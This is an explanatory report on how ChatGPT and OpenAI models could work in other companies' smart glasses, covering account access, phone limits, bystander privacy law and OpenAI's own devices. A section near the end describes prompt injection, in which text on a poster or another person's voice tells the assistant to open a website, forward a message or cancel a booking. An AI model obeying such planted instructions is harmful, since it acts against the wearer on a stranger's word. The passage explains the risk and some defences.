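OpenAI kept adding features to GPT-Live during the autumn, mostly for companies that handle phone calls. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a mid-October feature that lets an app act while the user is still speaking, followed by custom voices and nine new voices in German, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. On November 2, OpenAI made outbound calling available to every organisation that uses the API. As of November 5, OpenAI had listed no camera input for GPT-Live and no feature specifically for wearables. The closest thing in the developer guides is a brief example of a car assistant that resumes when the driver activates it, roughly as glasses with a button would.

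OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on November 19, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers had been using it since October 15, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). It is more reliable with letters and numbers and follows instructions better, which should help a wearer who reads out a booking code or asks for a train at a particular time. OpenAI charges the same for it as for GPT-Live-1.

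Some makers will also have to replace older AI models. OpenAI plans to shut down whisper-1, its hosted version of Whisper, on February 26, 2027. If the app for Brilliant Labs' Frame glasses still uses whisper-1 for translation, Brilliant Labs will have to change the app or translation will stop working on glasses people already own.

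## September to December 2026: account access, operating systems and device makers

By mid-September 2026, a maker of smart glasses could buy OpenAI's newest voice model but could not connect it to a customer's ChatGPT account. OpenAI partly changed this on September 29 at DevDay, its developer conference in San Francisco, by announcing that subscribers could use their ChatGPT plans in other companies' products. The partners OpenAI names on its help page all make software. A glasses maker that joined them would still depend on Apple and Google, which decide what apps can do on a phone. It would also compete with glasses that come with Google's or Meta's own assistant.

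### What the user's own ChatGPT would add

The wearer in Lisbon may have spent a week planning the trip in ChatGPT, but glasses with only model access can't use any of that. Some people also have more than one ChatGPT account, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each account keeps its own chats, memory, settings and subscriptions. On October 30, OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts on their phones and switch between them. Someone with a work account and a private one would need to be able to do the same on their glasses. Otherwise the assistant might have access to the meeting notes in their work account but not to the shellfish allergy saved in their private one.

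An account can also include connections to other services, such as email and a calendar. Phoenix reported from DevDay that ChatGPT's agents can use more than 4,000 apps. If the wearer asks when to leave for the airport, an assistant with account access could find the flight in their email. A maker with only model access could build this too, but it would have to connect to each email service itself and ask the wearer for permission again.

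The largest addition of the autumn was dots, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working on a task in the background. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it can continue when the user's laptop is closed. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) described testing one for a few days before the launch. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he had not read. OpenAI first offered dots on its more expensive plans, then extended them to ChatGPT Plus worldwide on December 2 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

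Agents like these should work well with glasses, because the wearer can hand over a task in one sentence and doesn't need to watch a screen. People can already call their dot from the ChatGPT phone app, so a wearer could presumably do it through any glasses paired as a headset. Users can also let a dot connect to their own computer. A wearer may therefore be able to ask for a document at home to be emailed to a colleague, without any work by the glasses' maker. Brockman's remarks in July had only implied this. Glasses used as a headset also benefit from improvements as soon as OpenAI releases them, such as the ChatGPT Voice upgrades reported in *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026). However, pairing glasses this way still doesn't let ChatGPT use their camera.

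An agent that can act for someone needs a reliable way to get their approval. When a dot looks, unprompted, for useful things to do, it can read from connected apps but can't send messages or change anything, according to Phoenix. For purchases, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13. OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian version of its release notes, explains that the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves the payment with biometrics such as Face ID or Touch ID.

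Smart glasses generally have no fingerprint reader or face scanner, so a wearer who wanted a dot to pay a restaurant deposit would have to take out their phone to approve it. A spoken "yes" would be quicker, but someone else at the table could say it. Without a display, the wearer also couldn't check the total and would find other mistakes harder to spot. Shipper often had trouble with permissions and dropped messages, and advised most people to wait a week or two before trying dots.

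### How a device gets permission to use an account

A device maker should not ask for a customer's ChatGPT password, because anyone with the password has full access to the account. The usual solution is a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give one company limited access to their account at another.

On glasses, the process would start in the companion app, where the wearer taps a button such as "Continue with ChatGPT". The app then opens a page run by OpenAI that lists the permissions the maker wants. The wearer signs in and approves or refuses the request on that page, so the maker never handles the password.

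If the wearer approves, OpenAI gives the maker a token, a long string of characters that works only for that wearer, that maker and those permissions. The maker sends the token with each later request, and OpenAI checks that it is still valid and covers the request. A token that only gives permission to use the wearer's plan, for example, would not let the maker read old conversations.

Tokens normally expire, and the account holder can usually cancel one early. Someone who left their glasses on a train could cut off that pair's access without changing their password or signing out on their laptop. Devices without a companion app can use a version of the same process in which the device displays a short code and the user types it in on a phone. Many televisions sign in this way, but most glasses have an app and wouldn't need to.

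### What "Sign in with ChatGPT" shares

OpenAI already had a sign-in system when DevDay began. It worked much like the "Sign in with Google" button and saved people from creating another password. Supabase, which provides databases for developers, announced a test version on July 29, six days after Brockman's briefing. OpenAI made the feature official on August 2 with six launch partners, according to Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026).

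At DevDay, OpenAI added the option to use a ChatGPT plan in a partner's product. Most of its announcements for outside developers that day were about bringing their software into ChatGPT, where OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) promised them an audience of 1.2 billion weekly users. Plan sharing is more relevant to glasses because it lets people use their ChatGPT plans in other companies' products.

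According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, a partner that signs someone in receives only their name, email address and, if they have one, profile picture. The partner asks separately for permission to use the person's plan, and the person can refuse and still sign in. If they accept, they can limit how much the partner uses. Neither permission lets the partner see ChatGPT conversations or memory.

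Partners can also ask for access to particular data or actions. In OpenAI's two examples, a website built with ChatGPT Sites can ask to use a visitor's connected apps, and HubSpot, which makes marketing software, can ask for access to a customer's ChatGPT advertising account. OpenAI has not described a similar permission for memory, but it could presumably create one that let glasses use the wearer's allergies and preferences without receiving whole conversations.

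On the present terms, a glasses maker would get customers who pay for their own use, but not an assistant that remembers them:

| | Maker's own API key | Sign in with ChatGPT | Glasses as a headset for the ChatGPT app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays OpenAI | The maker | The user, if they agree to share their plan | The user, or nobody on the free version |
| ChatGPT conversations and memory | No | No | Yes |
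| Connected services | Only those the maker connects | Only where OpenAI offers a separate permission | Yes |
| Camera in the glasses | Yes | Yes, if the maker builds it in | No |

OpenAI also collects information when someone signs in, including which partner they are using, what they agreed to share, their IP address and device identifiers. If a glasses maker became a partner, OpenAI would learn which of its users signed in through that maker's product.

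Phoenix reported that people could use their plans with 16 partners, and Shipper put the number at about 15. The help page names six initial partners for signing in: Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel. All six sell software or online services, and none is a device maker. The 16 partners for plan sharing may not match that list, so they could include a device maker.

Other companies can fill in a form to express interest in becoming partners. Partner access is much more restricted than the API, which Brockman said anyone could connect to, even though partners don't receive users' private conversations. OpenAI still has reason to be selective, because a badly run partner could use up the allowances in its customers' plans. A start-up making glasses can get an API key today but may not be accepted as a partner.

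### Who pays when the user brings a plan

The $20-a-month Plus plan does not cover API use, which OpenAI bills separately, according to its *What is ChatGPT Plus*. A Plus subscriber who buys glasses that use an OpenAI model through the API may therefore pay OpenAI directly for ChatGPT and also pay indirectly for the model in the glasses, through their price or a second subscription.

Plan sharing, which lets eligible Plus subscribers use their plan's allowance in participating tools, would remove that second payment if it covered glasses. A company selling a $300 pair would no longer lose money on customers who talked to the glasses a lot, so it could drop the daily limit or subscription it would otherwise need. It would also have less chance of earning anything after the sale, because the monthly payment would go to OpenAI.

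The allowance is shared, however, so a subscriber who used much of it on their glasses at the weekend might have less left for other work on Monday. OpenAI also sells credits for use beyond the plan's limits. *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* explains that sharing with partners is off by default and has separate credit controls, which should protect people from unexpected charges. Glasses would need to alert the wearer when the allowance ran out, since an assistant that suddenly stopped answering would seem broken.

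It is unclear whether voice conversations would qualify. The features OpenAI lists as using credits are Codex, ChatGPT Work and its tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, all of which carry out tasks on a computer. Conversation through glasses would be expensive to include. At the API's list price of 5 cents a minute for GPT-Live, a $20 subscription would buy 400 minutes a month, or about 13 minutes a day, with nothing left for the backend or anything else. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but the company would still have reason to set a limit.

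A maker also can't assume that every buyer subscribes. Shipper said the shared usage comes from Plus and Pro plans, so people on the free version would need another arrangement. The maker could pay for a few of their questions through its own API key and let subscribers use their plans to ask more. OpenAI covers the cost of anonymous questions in Siri because it hoped to reach iPhone owners, and it is unlikely to offer the same terms to a start-up with a few thousand customers.

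### What a phone lets a companion app do

To work reliably, the assistant would need both permission from OpenAI and a companion app that responds while the phone is locked and in the wearer's pocket. Whether the app can respond then depends on Apple or Google.

An iPhone suspends most apps soon after the user leaves them. Apple makes exceptions for tasks such as playing audio, making calls and communicating with a Bluetooth accessory. When the wearer presses a button on the glasses, a Bluetooth message can wake the companion app long enough to send a short question. A long conversation is harder, because the app has to keep an audio session running throughout. If the wearer has swiped the app closed, the iPhone generally won't wake it until they reopen it.

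Apple doesn't let apps use the iPhone's own camera in the background, but the glasses have a separate camera and send its pictures to the phone as accessory data. Bluetooth is slow for photographs and far too slow for good video, so makers often connect the glasses directly to the phone over Wi-Fi. On an iPhone, the user usually has to tap a confirmation on the screen to join that connection. A photo of one menu can go over Bluetooth if the wearer is willing to wait, but continuous video is much harder to provide.

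A glasses maker has partial control over wake words, the phrases that start an assistant without a button. Apple reserves the iPhone's always-on listening for Siri, so a companion app can't make a locked iPhone respond to "Hey ChatGPT". The maker can instead put a small chip in the frame that detects the maker's own phrase and wakes the app. This uses some of the glasses' battery but doesn't require Apple's permission.

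Apple has to give other companies' devices more access to iPhone features in the European Union. In March 2025 the European Commission ordered it, under the EU's Digital Markets Act, to open up several features, including background running of companion apps, display of the phone's notifications, simpler pairing and fast direct Wi-Fi. Apple was to introduce these in stages during 2025 and 2026. It challenged the order in court and argued that the rules would harm its users' privacy and security.

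If Apple carries out the order fully, glasses could work better with an iPhone in Europe than in the United States. Glasses makers would then have to decide whether to build features that only their European customers could use. The order deals mainly with the link between a phone and a device. It does not let an assistant on glasses operate other iPhone apps, which Brockman eventually wants the assistant to do.

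Android is more flexible than Apple's iOS. An app paired with a device can request permission to run in the background and to start when the device comes near. It can keep using the microphone if it shows a notification. Users can also replace Google's assistant as the default, although other assistants can't use the phrase "Hey Google". The same pair of glasses may therefore work more reliably with an Android phone than with an iPhone. A maker that sells to both iPhone and Android owners has to design for Apple's limits or give iPhone owners fewer features.

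### Google's and Meta's glasses

Google can offer an eyewear company much more than OpenAI can. It makes the operating system on most of the world's phones, Android XR for glasses, and the Gemini assistant. The American eyewear brand Warby Parker has worked with Google on $395 AI glasses designed to look like ordinary frames (Wahba, 2026, *Warby Parker is betting its next chapter on smart glasses*).

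This is very close to what Brockman described in July, with an AI company supplying the assistant and another company selling the glasses. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't need a third company's permission to run its assistant in the background on an Android phone. An eyewear brand that chose ChatGPT would have to find an operating system elsewhere or build its own software, then make it work with phones controlled by two of OpenAI's competitors.

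Google lets outside apps use Android XR glasses. With the developer tools it released in December 2025, an app running on the phone can use the glasses' speakers and camera, and the display on models that have one. OpenAI could use these tools to extend its ChatGPT app to the glasses without a deal with Warby Parker. Gemini would still be the built-in assistant, so wearers would have to choose to open ChatGPT. The low use of ChatGPT in Siri suggests that many wouldn't, although people who already pay for ChatGPT would have more reason to.

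In September 2025, Meta announced a toolkit that lets phone apps receive pictures and video from its glasses and use the glasses' microphones and speakers. In the first version, those apps could not use Meta's wake phrase or its assistant, Meta AI. During the preview, Meta let only selected partners release their apps to the public.

If Meta allowed it, OpenAI could use this toolkit to connect its phone app to Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The wearer would be signed in to their own account, and ChatGPT would receive a picture of the menu through the camera. No existing arrangement offers both, and this one would not require a new API for device makers. However, the wearer would probably have to start the conversation from the phone, and ChatGPT would depend on a competitor's continued approval.

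Meta has little reason to make ChatGPT easy to use on its glasses, because it wants people to use Meta AI there. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) describes dots as a competitor to Meta's popular Muse app. But glasses that work with ChatGPT might attract buyers who don't want Meta's assistant, and Meta earns money on each pair it sells. Smaller makers have a simpler choice, because most have no large AI model of their own to protect.

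### Makers that have announced ChatGPT, and one that reportedly plans it

Before July 2026, Solos and Brilliant Labs had both announced glasses that use OpenAI's technology through the API instead of the wearer's ChatGPT account. The phone maker Nothing may be next. On October 14, 2026, the leaker Roland Quandt posted that the company was preparing two pairs of smart glasses. *Nothing's first smart glasses leak reveals two very different bets* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that one pair has no camera and provides music, calls and access to the phone's own voice assistant. The other adds a camera, ChatGPT, translation and some unspecified features. Both are expected to have lenses that darken in bright light. Earlier reports said that Nothing aimed to release its first glasses in 2027 and would run the AI on the phone and in the cloud.

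Schoon (2026), in *Nothing reportedly launching two pairs of smart glasses*, covered the leak the same day and called the source reliable. That assessment is based on the leaker's record and does not separately confirm the plans. A product can also change a lot in the months before release, and an AI supplier is easier to replace than a camera or a frame.

It is unclear from the leak how deeply ChatGPT would be integrated into these glasses, as Keverenge notes. In 2024, the device maker Nothing offered a simple integration that let people who owned both its earbuds and one of its phones start a voice conversation in the ChatGPT app by pinching an earbud. A similar shortcut on glasses would let wearers use their own ChatGPT account without taking out their phone, but it would not by itself send ChatGPT anything from the camera.

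Another option is for Nothing to call an OpenAI model from its own app, as Solos does. The assistant could then use the camera, but Nothing would pay for each conversation. If the company became a Sign in with ChatGPT partner, subscribers might be able to cover that cost themselves. For the wearer to have both the camera and their ChatGPT memory, OpenAI would have to offer the company more than it has publicly offered its software partners.

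The phone maker Nothing has an advantage over a company that makes only glasses. It adapts Android for its own phones, so it could make sure the companion app keeps running on them and connects quickly to the glasses. Apple's restrictions would still apply to iPhone owners who bought the same pair. The camera-free pair would favour the assistant already on the phone, which for most people is Siri or Gemini, so ChatGPT would be prominent only on the model with a camera.

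## Cameras, microphones and the people nearby

CNET listed the camera among the things ChatGPT would need on other companies' glasses. That camera also captures waiters, passengers and friends who never chose to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dislikes talking to people who are wearing one. If OpenAI supplies the assistant anyway, it and the maker of the glasses will have to decide who is accountable to the people the camera captures.

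### What Altman said about smart glasses

In July 2025, outside the Sun Valley business conference, reporters asked Altman whether the thick-framed white sunglasses he was wearing were smart glasses. He replied "no, absolutely not, I don't like smart glasses", according to UploadVR's *OpenAI Reportedly Considering Making ChatGPT Glasses*. The remark was casual, and he gave no reason for his dislike.

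At an OpenAI town hall in January 2026, Sam Altman said he was ready for AI to "look at my whole computer", but not ready to "wear the glasses recording everything", according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman*.

Altman's remark that he found it "very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light" got the most attention. He made it to the journalist Alex Heath in the first episode of the Sources podcast. Sources' *Trailer* gives the date as September 1, 2026, and lists personal devices among the topics. Altman also said he doesn't wear smart glasses, according to TechRadar's *‘I find it very uncomfortable’*. When Heath asked about OpenAI's own hardware, Altman said that some devices suit a table, some a pocket and some the body, as Phoenix reported.

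None of this rules out ChatGPT on other companies' glasses. Gizmodo's *Looks Like Smart Glasses Are a ‘No’ for OpenAI* notes that Altman didn't say "never", and that some glasses have no camera. Altman's objection wouldn't apply to those. The head of Even Realities told Gizmodo that the company left out the camera for philosophical reasons, not because of cost or engineering.

He also seems fairly relaxed about how much an AI knows about its owner. In November 2025 he said OpenAI's planned device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" (Fortune, 2025), and the speaker OpenAI is reportedly developing has a camera. His discomfort is mostly with a camera on someone's face during a conversation. But a device that is aware of its owner's whole life would also have to pick up a good deal about other people's lives.

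### What the camera is good for

For most wearers, a camera in the glasses saves a little effort, since the traveller in Lisbon could photograph the menu with a phone. A blind traveller gains much more, because it is hard to point a phone accurately at something you can't see, and someone with a cane or a guide dog has only one hand free.

Envision makes AI glasses for blind people. Its co-founder Karthik says in an interview in Altium's *Smart Glasses Meet AI* that they read menus and other text, find the wearer's belongings and recognise friends and family. Camera glasses can also connect a wearer to a live human helper through services such as Be My Eyes, according to Scientific American. In *More Than Meets the Eye with Smart Glasses*, Haseltine reports early findings that such glasses make everyday tasks easier and less frustrating, particularly when used with existing mobility aids.

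Deaf wearers benefit from live captions of what other people say. Glasses need microphones and a display to provide these captions, but not a camera. The glasses still record the voice of the person speaking, who may not realise it.

*Smart glasses and online safety* (2026), from the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, adds that disabled people can use smart glasses without disclosing a disability to people who might discriminate, because the glasses look like ordinary ones. That resemblance also lets someone film strangers unnoticed. eSafety doesn't think accessibility and safety conflict in general, and they don't when someone uses the glasses to read a menu. Using them to recognise a friend's face is harder to reconcile with privacy, because software that can do this could also identify a stranger.

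How much a camera records depends on the product. A device can answer a question about a menu from one picture, but glasses that constantly place information over the wearer's view need a continuous camera feed. The technology journalist Nilay Patel, whom Willison quoted in July 2026, argues that companies can't build such glasses without sending the feed to the cloud and invading people's privacy, and that maybe they shouldn't build them.

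### Whether people notice the recording light

Camera glasses usually have a small light on the front that shows when they are recording. The data protection commissioner in Hamburg, Germany, took apart Meta's first-generation Ray-Ban glasses and published a 53-page report on September 10, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. It worked only for people standing close and looking straight at the frame.

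Their most relevant finding for an AI assistant is that the light on the second-generation glasses doesn't come on when the wearer is just asking Meta's assistant about the surroundings. On the older pair, it glows dimly. A waiter holding the menu in Lisbon might therefore get no signal, even if he knew about the light and looked for it.

Some wearers hide the light deliberately. Meta's glasses disable the camera when something covers the light, but the investigators found stickers and paints that hid the light without setting off the sensor. The glasses checked for a cover only at the start of a video, so a wearer could begin filming and then cover the light.

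Manufacturers have responded to this tampering. In July 2026 Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera on second-generation glasses if someone has damaged or altered the light, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's glasses also will not record with the light covered, and that they include face redaction and limits on data use. These measures make it harder to record with the light disabled or covered, but they don't help a bystander who doesn't notice a working light.

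Nobody knows how often that happens. Some authorities question the lights because nobody has tested them comprehensively in the field, according to CNIL's *Smart glasses* (June 2026), a compendium by the privacy regulators of the G7 countries. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that one study of people who wear camera glasses documented their experiences but did not measure how often bystanders noticed the recording. The closest thing to a count is an informal one by Brian X. Chen of the New York Times, who took 200 photos and videos in public without anyone looking at the light or confronting him, according to Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*. But he was only one wearer, and some people may have noticed and said nothing.

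In a French survey from January 2026, 67% of respondents thought smart glasses threatened privacy, according to *Smart glasses*, a leaflet from the Polish regulator UODO. eSafety cites a 2024 Australian study in which 17% of owners admitted using their glasses in a prohibited way, such as recording people without consent. The true share is probably higher, since some people won't admit to it.

eSafety wants manufacturers to fit an unmistakable indicator that users can't disable, and to blur the faces of people who have not consented. Blurring suits an assistant well, because it rarely needs the waiter's face to read the menu. It would, however, stop the glasses from recognising a blind wearer's friends unless those friends had agreed in advance.

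### What the law asks of the wearer

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts purely personal and household activity, but the Hamburg regulator reads this exemption more narrowly than most wearers would expect. Someone filming a grandchild's birthday might assume the exemption covers everything they do with their glasses. The regulator compares commuters to operators of body-worn cameras if they use an AI assistant to analyse strangers.

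Outside the exemption, the wearer becomes a *controller*, a person or company that decides why and how to use someone's data and has to justify it. The wearer could ask for consent, but would have to explain the recording before it started, and a dim light isn't enough. The wearer could instead claim a legitimate interest in recording, but the regulator thinks the bystander's interests would outweigh the wearer's in most everyday situations. As a result, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), wearers generally may not record people outside their close family and friends.

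The regulator may make exceptions for blind users case by case, partly because others can often infer from a cane or guide dog why the person is wearing the glasses. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the benefit eSafety describes, because a blind person who uses smart glasses to avoid disclosing a disability gives no such signal.

The German law firm Noerr disagrees. Its *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* argues that the household exemption permits purely private use, and warns that Germany could become an outlier in Europe. The argument is more convincing for a holiday photo that stays on the wearer's phone than for a picture that an assistant sends to a company's servers. Several EU court rulings support Hamburg by interpreting the exemption narrowly, though those cases were about other things, such as fixed cameras and online publication.

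Enforcement has been limited so far. In August 2026 the German human rights organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, and its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) called for a sales ban. The Hamburg commissioner can't order a ban, but the Federal Network Agency can. According to Notebookcheck, the agency said it was only monitoring the market and that sales remain legal as long as the glasses clearly signal recording. Sales could therefore become illegal if the agency accepts Hamburg's findings about the light.

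Regulators elsewhere have mostly issued advice. The French authority, CNIL, tells wearers to inform people nearby, switch off recording when they don't need it, and get explicit consent before publishing anyone's image. On October 13, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities published eight pages on smart glasses, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). The board also commissioned *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026), an interview study that describes people using the glasses to gather evidence against others in everyday disputes. A brighter recording light would warn the person being filmed, but it wouldn't remove the wearer's reason for filming.

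### Who holds the data when there are two companies

Most of these rules and complaints concern Meta, which makes both the glasses and the assistant. According to *Smart Classes im Krankenhaus*, an official reply from the data protection authority in the German state of Thuringia (TLfDI), the phone stores the recordings or passes them on to Meta, and the glasses work only with Meta's services. A bystander who recognises the brand at least knows which company to contact.

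When another company's assistant uses an OpenAI model, both that company and OpenAI receive a wearer's picture of a menu and the waiter behind it. A device maker that uses GPT-Live with its own backend might send the sound to OpenAI and the picture to a different AI company. Each company may keep a copy of what it receives for a while, and the wearer may have another copy on their phone.

Under the GDPR, the maker would normally be a controller in this arrangement, because it decides what the app collects and which model it calls. OpenAI would be a *processor*, a company that handles the data on the maker's behalf. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would not train its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opted in, and that it would normally delete the data after 30 days. These commitments don't cover the maker's own copy of the data, so they offer little protection if the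 maker is careless with it.

If the glasses connected to the wearer's ChatGPT account, OpenAI would decide much more for itself and would probably be a controller too. The wearer's ChatGPT settings would presumably determine whether OpenAI could train on data from the glasses, as they do in Siri.

| | Meta's glasses with Meta AI | Maker's assistant with an OpenAI model | Glasses connected to a ChatGPT account |
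|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that receive the picture | Meta | The maker and OpenAI | OpenAI, and the maker if its app handles the picture |
| Training on it | In the EU, yes, unless the wearer opts out | Not by OpenAI by default; the maker's policy covers the maker | Probably depends on the wearer's ChatGPT settings |
| Who should answer a bystander's deletion request | Meta and, outside the household exemption, the wearer | The maker, which must tell OpenAI to delete its copy, and possibly the wearer | Probably OpenAI, the maker for any copy it keeps, and possibly the wearer |

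Account access may be better for the wearer, but it could be worse for bystanders, such as a waiter. The Hamburg regulator's strongest objection to Meta is about training. It says that once a wearer leaves training switched on, the household exemption no longer applies, and the wearer and Meta become jointly responsible for the bystander's data. It found that neither consent nor legitimate interest would realistically justify using that data for training. The same reasoning would probably apply to OpenAI if it trained on pictures from glasses. OpenAI could avoid the problem by excluding those pictures from training, whatever the user's general setting.

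Deleting data is difficult even when only one company holds it. In Meta's app, deleting the chat history leaves the same questions in a separate voice log, and withdrawing permission to store voice recordings doesn't delete the old ones. Bystanders can object to their data being used for training, but the objection isn't retroactive and takes more effort than the wearer's own opt-out. A device maker using OpenAI's models would have to ensure that data is deleted from both its own systems and OpenAI's.

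The waiter has a more basic problem, because companies file recordings under the wearer's account and he doesn't know the wearer's name. He could give the time and place, but the company may not have stored the location. If he sent a photo of himself, the company would have to compare his face with its customers' pictures, which he might want to prevent. The most practical protection is to delete the picture as soon as the assistant has answered.

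People may also see the recordings. A class action in California accuses Meta of failing to disclose that its glasses send videos to contractors for human review. The suit followed reports that workers had seen nudity and people using the bathroom. With two companies involved, a wearer would need to check the review practices of both.

Regulators haven't yet divided these duties clearly. Australia's code on unlawful online material covers operating system providers and companies that make or supply equipment such as smart glasses, but eSafety's description of the code doesn't mention companies that only supply the AI model. Yet some of eSafety's demands, such as preventing wearers from looking up information about members of the public, depend on those companies. OpenAI can train its model to refuse to identify a stranger, but it can't stop a wearer from sending the same picture to a separate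 face-recognition service.

### When the assistant mistakes something for a command

People nearby can also affect the wearer. If the assistant can send emails and book tables as well as answer questions, its mistakes could go beyond misreading a menu, because it might act on words the wearer never said.

Someone could print a line on a poster telling AI assistants to open a certain website or forward a message, and smart glasses might follow it when the wearer looks at the poster. The AI model receives the wearer's question and the text in view together, and has no fully reliable way to tell which it should obey. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and it is already a familiar problem for AI agents that read websites and emails. With glasses, the instructions could be on anything the wearer looks at, and whoever wrote them needs no access to the device.

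They could also come from another person's voice. In Hamburg's tests, Meta's wake phrase worked almost only for the wearer, apparently because of how the five microphones are arranged, and false activations were rare. But the wake phrase only starts a conversation, so if the waiter then asks a colleague to cancel a table, the assistant has to recognise that he isn't talking to it. A recording of the wearer's voice would be even harder to reject.

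When OpenAI launched an agent that could use websites in July 2025, it said the agent would ask before taking consequential actions, such as buying something, and would require the user to watch it do certain sensitive tasks, such as sending email. OpenAI also trains its models to ignore planted instructions, but wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Limiting what the agent can do is a more dependable safeguard, and OpenAI does this with dots that are working unprompted.

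Wearers can't watch the agent work on glasses without a display, and having it ask before acting is less effective than on a phone. The assistant can read out "Send the contract to Maria?", but the wearer may not notice that it has the wrong Maria or the wrong contract. Reading out every detail would be safer, but wearers would soon stop listening. A maker could require full confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo and delay the others by a minute or so, so the wearer can cancel. A tap on the frame would be safer than a spoken "yes". The wearer should still have to approve anything with serious consequences on the phone, as with payments through ChatGPT Wallet.

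## OpenAI's own devices, May 2025 to December 2026

While other companies were putting its models into glasses, OpenAI was developing its own hardware. By early December 2026 it had shipped one product, a keypad for programmers. According to press reports, its first device for the general public will be a screenless speaker that costs more than $300 and goes on sale in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on a "family of devices", but has not announced the speaker or said whether the family includes glasses.

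Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees took its trade secrets to help build this hardware. OpenAI denies the allegation and countersued in November.

### The purchase of io

On May 21, 2025, Altman and Ive announced that OpenAI was buying io, a hardware start-up that Ive had founded the year before with several former Apple colleagues. The all-stock deal valued io at about $6.5 billion. OpenAI already owned 23% of io, so it paid about $5 billion for the rest. Ive's design studio, LoveFrom, stayed independent but took on the design work. Tang Tan, an io co-founder who had led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

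The announcement promised a new kind of device without showing one. Lovejoy (2025), in *The io device is mysterious and important*, called the announcement video a "strong candidate for most frustrating video of the year". Altman gave his reasons for the project on OpenAI's podcast the next month, saying that existing computers "were designed for a world without AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*).

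Altman told his staff more about the device than he told the public. The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed a recording of a staff call, reported that he said the device would be aware of its user's surroundings and fit in a pocket or on a desk. He also said that it wasn't a pair of glasses and that he hoped to release it by late 2026. A recording of the chief executive is better evidence than an unnamed source, but this was an early plan.

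In June 2025, Tan confirmed part of it under oath, stating that the prototype Altman had mentioned in the video was neither an in-ear device nor a wearable, and was at least a year from going on sale. The start-up iyO, which makes an earpiece, had sued OpenAI over the similarity between the names "iyO" and "io".

### From several ideas to a speaker

In September 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was working on something like a smart speaker without a display. The company was reportedly also considering glasses, a digital voice recorder and a wearable pin, and wanted to release its first device in late 2026 or early 2027.

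Other companies' experience may have made a pin less attractive. The start-up Humane released one in 2024 as an alternative to the smartphone, and critics complained that it was slow and overheated. HP bought the company for $116 million the next year and discontinued the pin. A speaker has more room for a battery than a pin does and can get rid of heat more easily.

In November 2025 Altman and Ive said they had their first prototypes, and Ive expected a product within two years. In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company was on track to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. In February an OpenAI vice-president told the court in the iyO case that the company would not use the name "io" for its hardware and would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

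Lehane was talking about an unveiling and the court filing was about deliveries, so both could still be right. But five months before Apple sued, the filing had ruled out the late 2026 release Altman had hoped for.

The Information published a more detailed report on February 20. According to MacRumors' summary, *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), the first product could be a smart speaker, due in early 2027, with a camera that helps it learn about its users and their surroundings. The Information wrote that the speaker would cost $200 to $300 and recognise its owner's face to approve purchases. OpenAI was also working on a smart lamp and considering glasses.

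### The speaker in Bloomberg's reports

OpenAI reportedly hired the head of engineering for Apple's Vision Pro headset in June 2026. The hire could mean OpenAI is developing glasses, but a headset engineer's experience fitting cameras, sensors and a battery into a small case would also be useful for a portable speaker.

Bloomberg described the speaker on July 14, citing people familiar with the project. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* that it has a camera, other sensors and a rechargeable battery, so its owner can carry it between rooms. It can control household appliances, play music, answer questions and respond to messages. OpenAI's staff reportedly call it a computer built for AI, not a speaker.

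The speaker's most unusual feature is a set of mechanical parts that move by themselves to make it seem alive. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares it to ElliQ, a device for older people that looks like a desk lamp, moves, and starts conversations several times a day. Bloomberg's sources also said the speaker would use personal information such as its owner's emails and become more proactive over time.

If these reports are right, the speaker would have everything that CNET thought ChatGPT needed on other companies' glasses. It could connect over home Wi-Fi without a phone, so Apple's limits on background apps wouldn't affect it. But it would probably stay at home, so it couldn't help someone read a menu abroad.

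Bloomberg reported on August 6 that OpenAI's first device would cost more than $300 (Mendes, *Report shares new pricing and design details about OpenAI's first device*, 2026) and be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker (TechSpot, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*, 2026). The Swiss site Watson gave 2027 as the launch year (Arianna, *Ein KI-Gerät für den Alltag*, 2026). Google announced a new Gemini speaker at $100, so OpenAI would have to persuade people to pay about three times as much.

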